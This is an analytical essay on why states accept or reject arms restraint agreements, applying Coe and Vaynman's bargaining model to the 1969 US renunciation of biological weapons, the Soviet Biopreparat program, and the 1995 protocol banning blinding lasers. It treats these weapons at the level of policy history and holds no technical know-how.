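# Military value and the record of arms restraint agreements

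## Why military value should matter to arms agreements

Arms control agreements set limits on which weapons states may develop, build, keep or use. Modern attempts go back to 1868, when a group of mostly European states met in St Petersburg and renounced small exploding bullets. In 1899 delegates to a peace conference at The Hague adopted declarations against expanding bullets, gas shells and explosives dropped from balloons. Governments have since signed treaties on battleships, nuclear missiles, landmines and many other weapons. Some of these agreements held for decades, and others broke down in the first war that tested them.

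A common reading of this record is that states give up the weapons they did not much want. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) attributes the difference to military value. If that is right in general, states are less likely to agree to halt the development of AI that their armed forces prize. But the common reading conflates two ideas that have different consequences.

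### Low value and cancelling value

Military value here means what a weapon adds to a state's security or power, as that state judges it at the time. The military-value claim is that states renounce weapons mainly when this value is low or when each side's weapons cancel out the other's.

A government loses little by giving up a weapon of low military value, such as one that endangers its own users or does a job that another weapon does better. It can sign a ban on such a weapon without trusting its rivals, because a rival who cheats also gains little.

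A mutually cancelling weapon helps a state only if its rival lacks it. If both build it, both have spent money and neither is ahead. But a state may gain a great deal from being the only owner, and may face disaster if only its rival has the weapon. So each government would rather neither side had it than both, but would also like to cheat, a pattern game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement on such a weapon needs a way to catch cheats, while an agreement on a useless weapon hardly needs one.

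The claim concerns a weapon's value "as that state judges it at the time", so testing it requires evidence of low value other than the ban itself, such as budgets, war plans or what officers told their governments before the signing. If an observer infers from a ban that the weapon must have been useless, no ban could ever count against the claim.

### What counts as restraint

States can also hold back in different ways, and the claim does not apply equally to all of them. Renunciation means giving up a whole class of weapon, including possession. Parties to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, for example, may neither make nor stockpile them. Limitation caps weapons that the parties keep, as New START did for the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia until it expired in 2026. A use restriction does not limit possession but regulates how or against whom a state may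 use a weapon, as the 1907 Hague rule against bombarding undefended towns did. Under tacit restraint, states hold back without a written agreement. Lamberth and Scharre's example is the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill more by radiation than by blast, which the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying during the Cold War.

The military-value claim is about giving up a weapon entirely. Governments that would never abolish a weapon may still cap it or agree not to fire it at certain targets. Use restrictions have a poor record in war, however. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts from antiquity to the present, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) find that complete bans have mostly held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. They also find that legal form makes little difference. States have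 broken binding treaties and kept to informal understandings, and it is fear of retaliation in kind that restrains an army in war.

The political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991 offers some systematic support for that last point. Lamberth and Scharre report that Morrow found a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. This is close to the part of the claim about cancelling, that a weapon loses much of its appeal if the enemy will use it in return.

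### Three accounts of why restraint succeeds

Lawyers and security analysts have tried to say more exactly which weapons states will agree to restrain. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) reviewed the legal history from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons and identified six traits of the weapons themselves that bear on whether states accept limits.

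Effectiveness comes first, and Watts splits it in two. A weapon may give access to enemies who were previously out of reach, or it may give dominance, the power to win outright. Incendiary weapons are the example of access. Flame reaches defenders inside fortifications in a way that few other weapons can match, and despite long campaigns against incendiaries states have accepted only limits on their use near civilians. Nuclear weapons are the example of dominance. The other five traits are these:

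- Novelty, where the record is mixed. States accepted early restraints on bombing from the air but resisted them on submarines.
- Deployment. Once armed forces have a weapon in service they tend to resist a ban on it, though not always for ever.
- Medical compatibility. States readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because surgeons cannot find them, while weapons that cause ordinary trauma have mostly escaped regulation.
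- Disruptiveness. Established powers often try to outlaw a weapon that threatens their position, as the medieval Church did with the crossbow, and they nearly always fail.
- Notoriety, meaning public revulsion, which makes regulation easier.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof considers only bans and identifies eight factors that affect whether they succeed. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate. It is less likely to succeed if the weapon has proved militarily useful or is the only means to some end. The other four factors are whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether earlier law already covers the weapon, whether advocacy groups and public opinion push for a ban, and how many states (and which ones) will join.

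Scharre and Lamberth's own scheme has two parts, desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to political or strategic stability. Feasibility depends on whether states can say clearly what is forbidden, control their own forces well enough to comply, and check on each other, and on how many of them have to agree.

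All three accounts put effectiveness first. Watts finds that humanitarian concerns have seldom led states to give up an effective weapon. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, but they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states cannot ban a useful one. Their main evidence is gas. The threat of gas alone forces enemy troops to wear masks, which restrict their sight and breathing and worsen their aim, yet most states do without it. This shows that states can ban a weapon with some military value, but not that they will give up a decisive one. Watts rates gas low, as a weapon that terrorizes or harasses but never offered the prospect of winning a war.

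None of these schemes assigns weights to its factors. Watts concedes that politics, culture, religion, timing and even personalities may matter more than any trait of the weapon, and that a technology can be hard to ban but still open to limits on its use. With six or eight unweighted factors, an analyst can explain nearly any outcome once it is known, but predicting one is harder. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the six traits to weapons that select targets by themselves and concluded that a specific treaty was unlikely soon. Uncertainty about the weapons' effectiveness was a major reason for that conclusion, so unknown value counted against a treaty much as high value would.

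The lists also give no reason why a weapon's power should stop two rivals from agreeing to ban it if both would be better off without it.

### A model of the bargain

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the money wasted on arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, some 2.2% of everything it produced. Two rivals who arm against each other could in principle negotiate the same political outcome and keep the money. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the obvious explanation for why rivals seldom do this, is incomplete, because a state can always let its rival inspect its forces. A fuller explanation would also have to cover why states refuse to show each other enough to remove that fear.

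Their model has two states, A and B, which bargain repeatedly over disputes worth 1 per period. B can secretly invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and if it does, B is stronger from then on and A has to concede more. Whenever B invests, A finds evidence of it with probability τ (tau). A can respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking, and the model treats all three as costly conflict.

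Under a deal B does not arm, and A rewards B with better terms than B could otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the reward stops and both go back to whatever they would have done with no deal. Suppose that there are no inspectors and A relies on its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal can then hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where δ (delta) is the weight that states put on the next period compared with this one, S is the joint gain from having a deal, and G is what B gains by arming successfully, compared with the punishment for getting caught.

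The right-hand side is B's incentive to arm. B pays k now for a chance λ of gaining G next period. The left-hand side is what B risks by arming. S is the largest reward A could offer without being worse off than with no deal. B loses that reward if the arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, and also if it fails and A notices, which happens with probability τ(1−λ).

For example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05 and S = 1. The whole future stream of disputed goods is then worth 10, so the deal saves a tenth of it. The right-hand side is −0.05 + 0.09G. If A detects one attempt in five (τ = 0.2), the left-hand side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.18) = 0.252, and the deal holds for any G up to 0.302/0.09, or about 3.4. If A detects four in five (τ = 0.8), the left-hand side rises to 0.738 and the limit on G rises to about 8.8.

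The same arithmetic can also be solved for the detection rate that a weapon of a given value requires. That rate is only 5% for a G of 2, but 38% for a G of 5 and 72% for a G of 8. High military value therefore means a deal needs a higher detection rate, but does not alone rule the deal out.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring had no side effects, some imperfect level of monitoring would support a deal no matter how strong the temptation. In the example, perfect detection supports a G of up to 10.6, which is more than everything in dispute.

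That result, however, assumes that little arming can succeed between one observation and the next. Coe and Vaynman's proof, in the online appendix, takes k and λ to be as small as necessary. In the table, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other values stay the same.

| Chance of detection (τ) | Largest G a deal survives, slow arming (λ = 0.1) | Largest G a deal survives, fast arming (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
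| 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 10.6 | 3.5 |

A deal is weaker when arming is fast and detection is certain than when arming is slow and satellites catch just over one attempt in five. So how quickly a cheater can finish arming matters about as much as the military value of the weapons. Perhaps a deal can survive any temptation to cheat if the other side finds out early enough.

In the example, only one state might cheat. The appendix also covers the case where both can arm, which is the natural setting for a mutually cancelling weapon. The joint gain S must then outweigh both states' temptations to cheat. For two identical states with the slow-arming numbers, the limits on G fall from 3.4 and 8.8 to about 2.0 and 4.7. This fall somewhat overstates the difficulty, because in practice S should be larger when both sides save the cost of arming.

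A weapon of low military value has a small G, so even poor intelligence will support a ban. A cancelling weapon can have a large G, and a deal then depends on detection and on how much money and danger the two sides would save. The model also gives a reason why a cap may be easier to agree on than abolition. As Coe and Vaynman point out, a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains less by hiding a few more than a state allowed none, so its rival need not watch it as closely.

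Watts's list and the model differ on a weapon that is very valuable but slow to build and easy to see. Its effectiveness counts heavily against regulation on the list, but a deal is quite possible under the model. They also differ on a moderately useful weapon that a state could make quickly in an ordinary factory, for which a deal is less likely under the model than under the list.

The model simplifies by assuming that both states know G, whereas real governments have often had to guess what a new weapon would be worth. It includes only two states, so it leaves out weapons that a state wants for use against a third country. It also assumes that A's evidence may miss cheating but never falsely indicates it, and Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain. The worked example also holds S fixed as G changes, although in the full model S depends on what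 the two sides would do without a deal.

### What inspectors see besides the weapon

Where spies and satellites are not enough to verify compliance, B has to admit inspectors. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles will also learn about its layout, its defenses and perhaps its shortages of supplies. All of this would help A in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this tension between proving compliance and protecting military secrets the transparency-security trade-off.

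A deal with inspectors therefore needs enough monitoring to make cheating not worthwhile for B, but not so much that A, having learned B's weaknesses, would rather attack or arm against them than keep its side of the bargain. Any level between this minimum and maximum will work, but if the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one.

The weapon with a G of 5 needs 38% detection. If A's satellites manage only 20%, inspectors have to make up the difference. If B can safely open up enough for A to catch 60% of attempts, the two can settle anywhere from 38% to 60%. If B's limit is 30%, they cannot settle. (The full condition also allows for the chance that A might strike while B is open to inspection, which this example ignores.) B's refusal in the 30% case is no evidence that B is cheating, although A may well take it that way.

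The gap between the floor and the ceiling depends partly on the weapon. Inspections must be more intrusive for small items that a state can make quickly, at many sites, or in plants that look civilian. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Under a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Under a ban on turning existing material into bombs, inspectors could have to search any number of military bases for a small, quick activity that resembles conventional explosives testing. The second ban would therefore require much more access, and to much more sensitive places.

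How much an inspection visit reveals also depends on the state. In a country with a free press, where private firms own the sites, visitors learn little that newspapers haven't already reported. In a closed country where the army runs the factories and also protects the regime, the same visit may expose weak forces, corruption or dissent.

In the model, a more valuable weapon raises the floor and lowers the ceiling. The more B could gain by refusing inspection and arming openly, the better the terms A must offer to prevent that. A then keeps less for itself, so fewer exposed secrets are enough to make A prefer an attack to the deal. Armed forces probably also tend to keep the weapons they prize most close to their other secrets, which would lower the ceiling further. The trade-off would then be worst for the weapons whose control would matter most, and the record would look as though value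 alone determined whether a weapon was controlled. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with cases from the interwar years, the Cold War and Iraq.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest what might ease the problem. A third party could do the inspecting and report only whether the state had complied, though both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it. Rivals with open societies should find each other easier to monitor. Better sensing from outside the country avoids the trade-off because neither state has to admit inspectors. But it works best on large objects with no civilian counterpart, so Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit this way than cyber weapons of similar impact.

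## Biological weapons and the 1972 convention

Biological weapons spread living organisms or their toxins to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States without asking any other country to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and nearly every state has since joined it. This history seems to support the military-value claim easily if the weapons were useless and nobody minded giving them up. Declassified papers can be used to check whether the US government saw them that way. The Soviet Union's behavior is harder to explain on this account, because it signed the convention and then greatly expanded its program.

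### The review of 1969

On April 30, 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger ordered one on May 28, in National Security Study Memorandum 59. Mauroni (2014) reprints many of the papers with commentary in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* and considers the motive largely political. The government faced criticism for using tear gas in Vietnam, for an accident that exposed soldiers on Okinawa to nerve agent, and for another accident involving sheep at the Dugway Proving Ground.

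By October the National Security Council staff had summarized the findings. Biological agents were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confidently predict or confine the effects. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and they were too slow for retaliation, since the United States would have to notice that it was under attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. Incapacitating agents, which make people sick for some days, might help only against an unprepared opponent that could not escalate.

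Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger on October 22 to support an earlier panel's recommendation to renounce biological weapons, stop procuring them and destroy the stocks. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, sent him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). State Department officials supported research limited to defense, as did Laird.

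The real disagreement was inside the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, wanted to keep a full capability. Their representative at a meeting on October 30, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, argued that biological weapons would be highly effective against a civilian population. He also said an incapacitating agent could be used in capturing an island, since it would cause a high fever within two to four days that would last a week or ten days. He warned that if there were ever a strict nuclear agreement, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it.

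When the National Security Council met on November 18, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, presented the program as cheap insurance. It cost $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but would need two or three years to restart if it closed. DuBridge doubted the program's value for retaliation, since the effects of an attack might take two weeks to appear, and those of a reply two weeks more. According to the minutes that Mauroni reprints, Wheeler then conceded that the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like to see a minimal research program "pointed to defense". Laird, who spoke later, said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the United States should renounce them.

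Nixon announced the decision a week later. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) stated that the United States would renounce lethal and incapacitating agents and limit itself to defensive research, which could still include any offensive work the defenses required. Nixon publicly cited "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and spoke of setting an example, but he also privately saw a political benefit. Wampler recounts that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

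Acting alone also avoided the problem of verifying a treaty. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" of determining whether another country could produce the weapons. William Cargo of the State Department said this mattered less if the United States planned to limit itself to research anyway. None of the main arguments for renunciation depended on what the Soviet Union did.

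### Useless to whom?

The evidence that Washington saw little military value in biological weapons is the right kind because it predates the ban and comes from budgets, stocks and military advice. Wheeler measured the stockpile in pounds, not tons. He must have left out crop diseases, since the National Security Council staff put the yearly replacement of wheat rust alone at 16 tons. When officials listed the arguments for keeping lethal chemical weapons, one was that the United States would lose bargaining leverage by giving them up for nothing. They did not list that argument for lethal biological weapons. Nixon kept the chemical weapons, so revulsion at poison and disease can't be the whole explanation either.

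Calling biological weapons useless still overstates the case. In 1961 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered tests to find out whether chemical and biological weapons could be effective, according to Dawn's *50 secret US biological and chemical weapons tests disclosed*. The Department of Defense's *Shady Grove* (2001) describes one of the tests at sea, held in the Pacific in 1965, and reports that the wider series was meant to determine how vulnerable American warships were and how they could keep fighting after an attack. Another trial had aims beyond defense. According to the Department of Defense's *Big Tom Update* (2003), it was meant to evaluate whether a biological attack on an island complex was feasible, along with the doctrine and tactics for delivering one. The testers released a harmless stand-in for a real agent along a line, then measured how far it drifted, how much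 ground it covered, and how well it penetrated jungle canopy and typical fortifications.

Results from the test programs reached the officials who were debating the weapons in 1969. A footnote in their options paper, which Mauroni reprints, cites "results of testing to date" as grounds for thinking that the effects could be controlled in anything short of a strategic attack. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency told the October meeting that experiments had shown the weapons would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. At the same meeting, Vincent McRae of the science adviser's office said there was little data for judging them even in the island case. These statements are compatible because a trial with a harmless stand-in can show where the cloud goes, but not how many people will fall ill, how badly, or on which day, all of which a commander planning a landing needs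 to know.

The trials therefore support the view that the weapons could reach people over a wide area. They did not show that the United States needed the weapons for any task it could not do better some other way. Kissinger asked why anyone would need biological weapons if nuclear ones were already in use. Vannoy answered that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Mauroni regards Kissinger's point as popular but insufficient, and questions whether a president without the means to reply in kind would go straight to nuclear weapons if an enemy used disease against American troops. Wheeler raised the same worry in front of Nixon. The objection is fair, but a reply in kind that takes a month to have any effect would have been a poor alternative.

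Another argument for renunciation grows stronger the more effective the weapons are. A state with a nuclear arsenal can already destroy any enemy's cities, so another weapon that can do the same adds little. For a state that cannot afford nuclear weapons, a cheap weapon of mass destruction might add a great deal. The nuclear powers are then better off if nobody has one, and they have reason not to pioneer such weapons themselves. Officials had the information to make this argument. At the October meeting everyone agreed that a country could achieve a biological capability before a nuclear one, and the National Security Council staff thought virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents. American intelligence analysts also believed that the Soviets had learned about the agents partly from open American literature, so American research was already helping others.

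It is hard to tell how much this argument influenced Nixon. Kissinger left it out of the arguments he listed for Nixon on November 17, which emphasized doubtful control, doubtful effectiveness and the sufficiency of the nuclear deterrent. But it changes what can be concluded from the case. The weapons may have had little value to the United States because it was already so strong, and much more value to a weaker state. A weapon that helps the weaker side gain on the stronger is closer to Watts's disruptive weapon, which established powers nearly always fail to outlaw, than to a mutually cancelling weapon, which leaves both rivals level.

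### What the convention bans

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, and after Nixon's decision the United States could support one. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its depositaries.

The 1972 convention is a full renunciation. The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that protective or other peaceful purposes do not justify. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile use, and they had to destroy or convert their existing stocks and equipment within nine months. The text has no separate article against use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited, but a state without such weapons cannot use them.

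The prohibition depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. This makes the convention hard to evade by inventing a new agent, but it also makes compliance very hard to check from outside. Kissinger said in 1969 that without an intrusive inspection, the United States could not tell whether a plant was making biological weapons, let alone whether the work was offensive or defensive. His colleagues also discussed whether ordinary drug factories could make such weapons. Vannoy doubted it because of the special controls and packaging, but he conceded that converting them in wartime might take less than the two or three years needed for a new plant.

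The convention provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states, including the three depositaries, can veto any action. In the late 1980s the parties also agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not submit them. The one serious attempt to add an inspection system ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

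Coe and Vaynman's model helps show how much this made the ban depend on the weapons' low military value. In the example with slow arming, a rival that detects one attempt in five can sustain a deal for a weapon with a G (the gain from arming successfully) of up to 3.4. If it detects none, the left-hand side of the condition shrinks to 0.09 and the limit on G falls to about 1.6. Nixon's decision weakened the terms further in one respect. A deal in the model holds because a cheater would lose a reward, but the United States had promised to destroy its stocks before there was a treaty and never threatened to rebuild them if Moscow cheated. With no reward at stake, the deal holds only if arming is barely worth its own cost, which in the example means a G below about 0.6. The Soviet Union had other things to lose if it was caught, such as better relations with Washington, so the true limit was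 probably higher. Even so, a ban on these terms was safe only if the weapons were worth very little to every party that could make them.

### The Soviet program

Soviet leaders valued biological weapons highly. The Soviet armed forces had worked on them since the 1920s, and in 1973 and 1974, shortly after signing the convention, the leadership set up an organization called Biopreparat. It was officially a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and drugs, but its secret task was to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons, for instance by making bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

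Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat's size comes from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, in 1992. By Alibek's account, it employed more than 30,000 people at some 40 sites, with more in the military's laboratories. One plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to be able to produce 300 tons of anthrax in ten months once war threatened. Defectors have reasons to exaggerate the importance of their work, but later visits to several of the sites confirmed that the program was enormous. The United States, by contrast, had a little over 200 pounds of anthrax to destroy, according to Wampler.

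The most visible sign of the program was an accidental release of anthrax in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city and challenged Moscow about it, but could not prove it was responsible. Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, at one stage found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published a map of the victims' locations. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometers away along the same line. The team estimated that the leak could have been less than a gram of spores. The accident was in effect a field trial of a real agent, and it confirmed the fear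 that a small release could kill at a distance.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when it happened in 1979. He also admitted that the offensive program had continued in breach of the convention, and ordered it to end. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories.

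### Why Moscow judged differently

American analysts had expected the Soviets to see the weapons much as Washington did. In a 1969 intelligence estimate, reprinted by Mauroni, they reported recent signs of weapons development and could find no innocent explanation for Soviet work on turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. But they thought the Soviets probably doubted the weapons' usefulness in many battlefield situations, because the effects were delayed and unpredictable. They also thought political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. The analysts admitted they knew little. After the CIA director's briefing, Nixon remarked, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs."

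Suspicion is one explanation for the difference. Wampler suggests several reasons why the Soviets doubted that the United States had ended its program. A retired general who had headed the American program claimed in 1964 that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt an invasion of Western Europe. The defensive research that Nixon allowed left room for offensive studies. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, against Nixon's order. Suspicion may well have kept the Soviet program going, but the CIA disclosure cannot explain why the program expanded, because Biopreparat already existed by then.

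The American and Soviet militaries also planned for different wars. American officials could not identify anything useful that disease would add to a nuclear exchange. Soviet planners, according to Alibek, intended to use contagious agents such as smallpox and plague against distant cities in a total war, and other agents against the enemy's rear areas, well away from Soviet troops. A two-week delay matters less for such uses than for retaliation or an island landing. The 1969 estimate also hinted at this kind of planning, citing evidence that Soviet front commanders might receive biological weapons if their forces were being driven back.

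Leading Soviet biologists had a further interest in a weapons program, since military money could rebuild a field that Stalin's hostility to genetics had wrecked. And with no inspections, the Soviet Union could expect to be the only great power with biological weapons once the Americans had disarmed. Russia has not opened the archives that would show how much each of these considerations mattered.

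Military value here means what a state judges it to be at the time, so biological weapons could have a different value for each superpower. The United States spent about $7 million a year on them, while the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of staff, and each judgment made some sense given the state's other weapons and the war it expected. Both cases fit the claim fairly well, since the United States rated the weapons low and gave them up, and the Soviet Union rated them highly and kept them. But the reasoning may be circular in the Soviet case, because the main evidence that Moscow valued the weapons is that it kept building them. Alibek's account of the war plans is more independent evidence, but it comes from one man.

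The case also shows that a state can sign a treaty and still violate it on a large scale. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the most successful arms agreements despite its violators, which is reasonable if success is measured by how many states have not pursued biological weapons. But for some two decades the Soviet Union, a depositary of the treaty, ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States' low opinion of the weapons was a good guide to its own conduct but a poor guide to Soviet conduct.

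### Compliance and the talks since 2022

American officials do not believe that Russia ever fully ended its biological weapons program. In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive program in violation of the convention, and that North Korea has one as well. It also raised concerns about work in China and Iran. Russia denies the charge and has made its own about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 it became the first state to file a formal complaint under the convention with the Security Council. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

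In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda for the first time since 2001. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed to create two bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help poorer members, but it could not reach the required consensus. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. The group ended 2025 without an agreed package. The convention's next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

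## The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. They adopted Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, in Vienna on October 13, 1995, when an American and a Chinese company each had a portable laser close to production. The protocol requires little of states compared with the biological weapons convention, and nobody has proved a violation of it. Campaigners have cited it since its adoption as proof that states can ban a weapon before armies field it, but how much it proves depends on what the armies gave up.

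### What the protocol prohibits

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. On a literal reading, the ban does not cover a laser designed to blind only people looking through binoculars or a gunsight.

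*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, by the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996), describes the remaining articles and how delegates arrived at them. Article 2 requires parties to take all feasible precautions, including training, against permanently blinding people with any laser system. Article 3 exempts blinding that is incidental to a legitimate military use, such as an attack on optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and seriously disabling, and equates serious disability with being unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. A leading eye specialist told delegates that this scale suits cataracts better than laser burns, which destroy patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

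Armies could therefore keep rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and designators, which mark it for a guided weapon. They could also keep dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm the eye, and anti-sensor lasers, which jam or damage cameras and night sights. The protocol does not prohibit using a laser to burn a soldier to death. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* cites this anomaly as an argument against the approach of banning particular technologies.

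The protocol also lets states develop, make and stockpile blinding lasers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it provides for no inspections or sanctions. Because it bans only the use and transfer of these lasers, it is much weaker than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

### How the campaign succeeded

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, and the few interested in having them opposed the wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one of them, the experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

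The Vienna conference was supposed to tighten the rules on landmines, and Doswald-Beck credits persistent Swedish pressure for leaving room on its agenda for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favor of a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but the conference would probably decide by consensus, so a single objection could block it.

Two products then made the danger seem more immediate. That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. According to the maker's specifications, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the device weighed nearly 73 pounds and could injure a naked eye two to three kilometers away. The American device, the Laser Countermeasure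 System, was mounted on an M-16 rifle. The US Army stated that the system could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. It planned to buy about 2,500 of them at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programs in May 1995, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry. The Pentagon reviewed its policy. On August 31 the Army's $16.8 million contract for the first rifle lasers went through. The next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind unenhanced vision permanently, and would support negotiations to prohibit them. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had chosen the words to protect the rifle laser, which the Army classified as an anti-sensor device. But on October 5 the Army received orders to stop the program, and the Pentagon announced the cancellation a week later,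 the day before the protocol was adopted.

Perry's wording became the basis of Article 1. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose, so the Red Cross pressed for wording that also covered lasers designed to blind as one of several functions. Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The delegates also ran out of time for an Austrian proposal to hold consultations about compliance. They did not have to face the transparency-security trade-off, because they left out everything that would have required inspectors.

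Negotiators had more trouble with the misuse of permitted lasers. The original draft would have forbidden using any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. The compromise, Article 2, places the duty on the state instead of the soldier.

### What armies gave up

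Most evidence from before the ban suggests the weapons had modest military value. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield lasers without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the programs and concluded that the weapons would add little to what guided weapons already did. A soldier firing a laser could not easily tell whether he had hit anything, or by how much he had missed. The group had a reason to find low military value, since it was arguing legally that the weapons caused suffering out of proportion to their military advantage. But the Army acknowledged in July 1995 that it had not developed tactics or doctrine for them.

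An Army legal opinion of 1994 is more telling because it defended blinding lasers. It argued that soldiers would use them only at ranges where the enemy was also exposed to equal or worse injury from other lawful weapons. This was meant to show that a laser was no crueler than a rifle, but it also implies that soldiers could use a rifle instead.

Some officers disagreed. The Marine Corps ranked a similar laser fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and the Army was still buying the rifle laser the day before Perry's announcement. When the Pentagon canceled the rifle laser, a spokesman said that it had little real value and that its backpack kept a soldier from carrying anything else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. The spokesman made that judgment after the policy had changed, so it is weaker evidence than the legal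 opinion.

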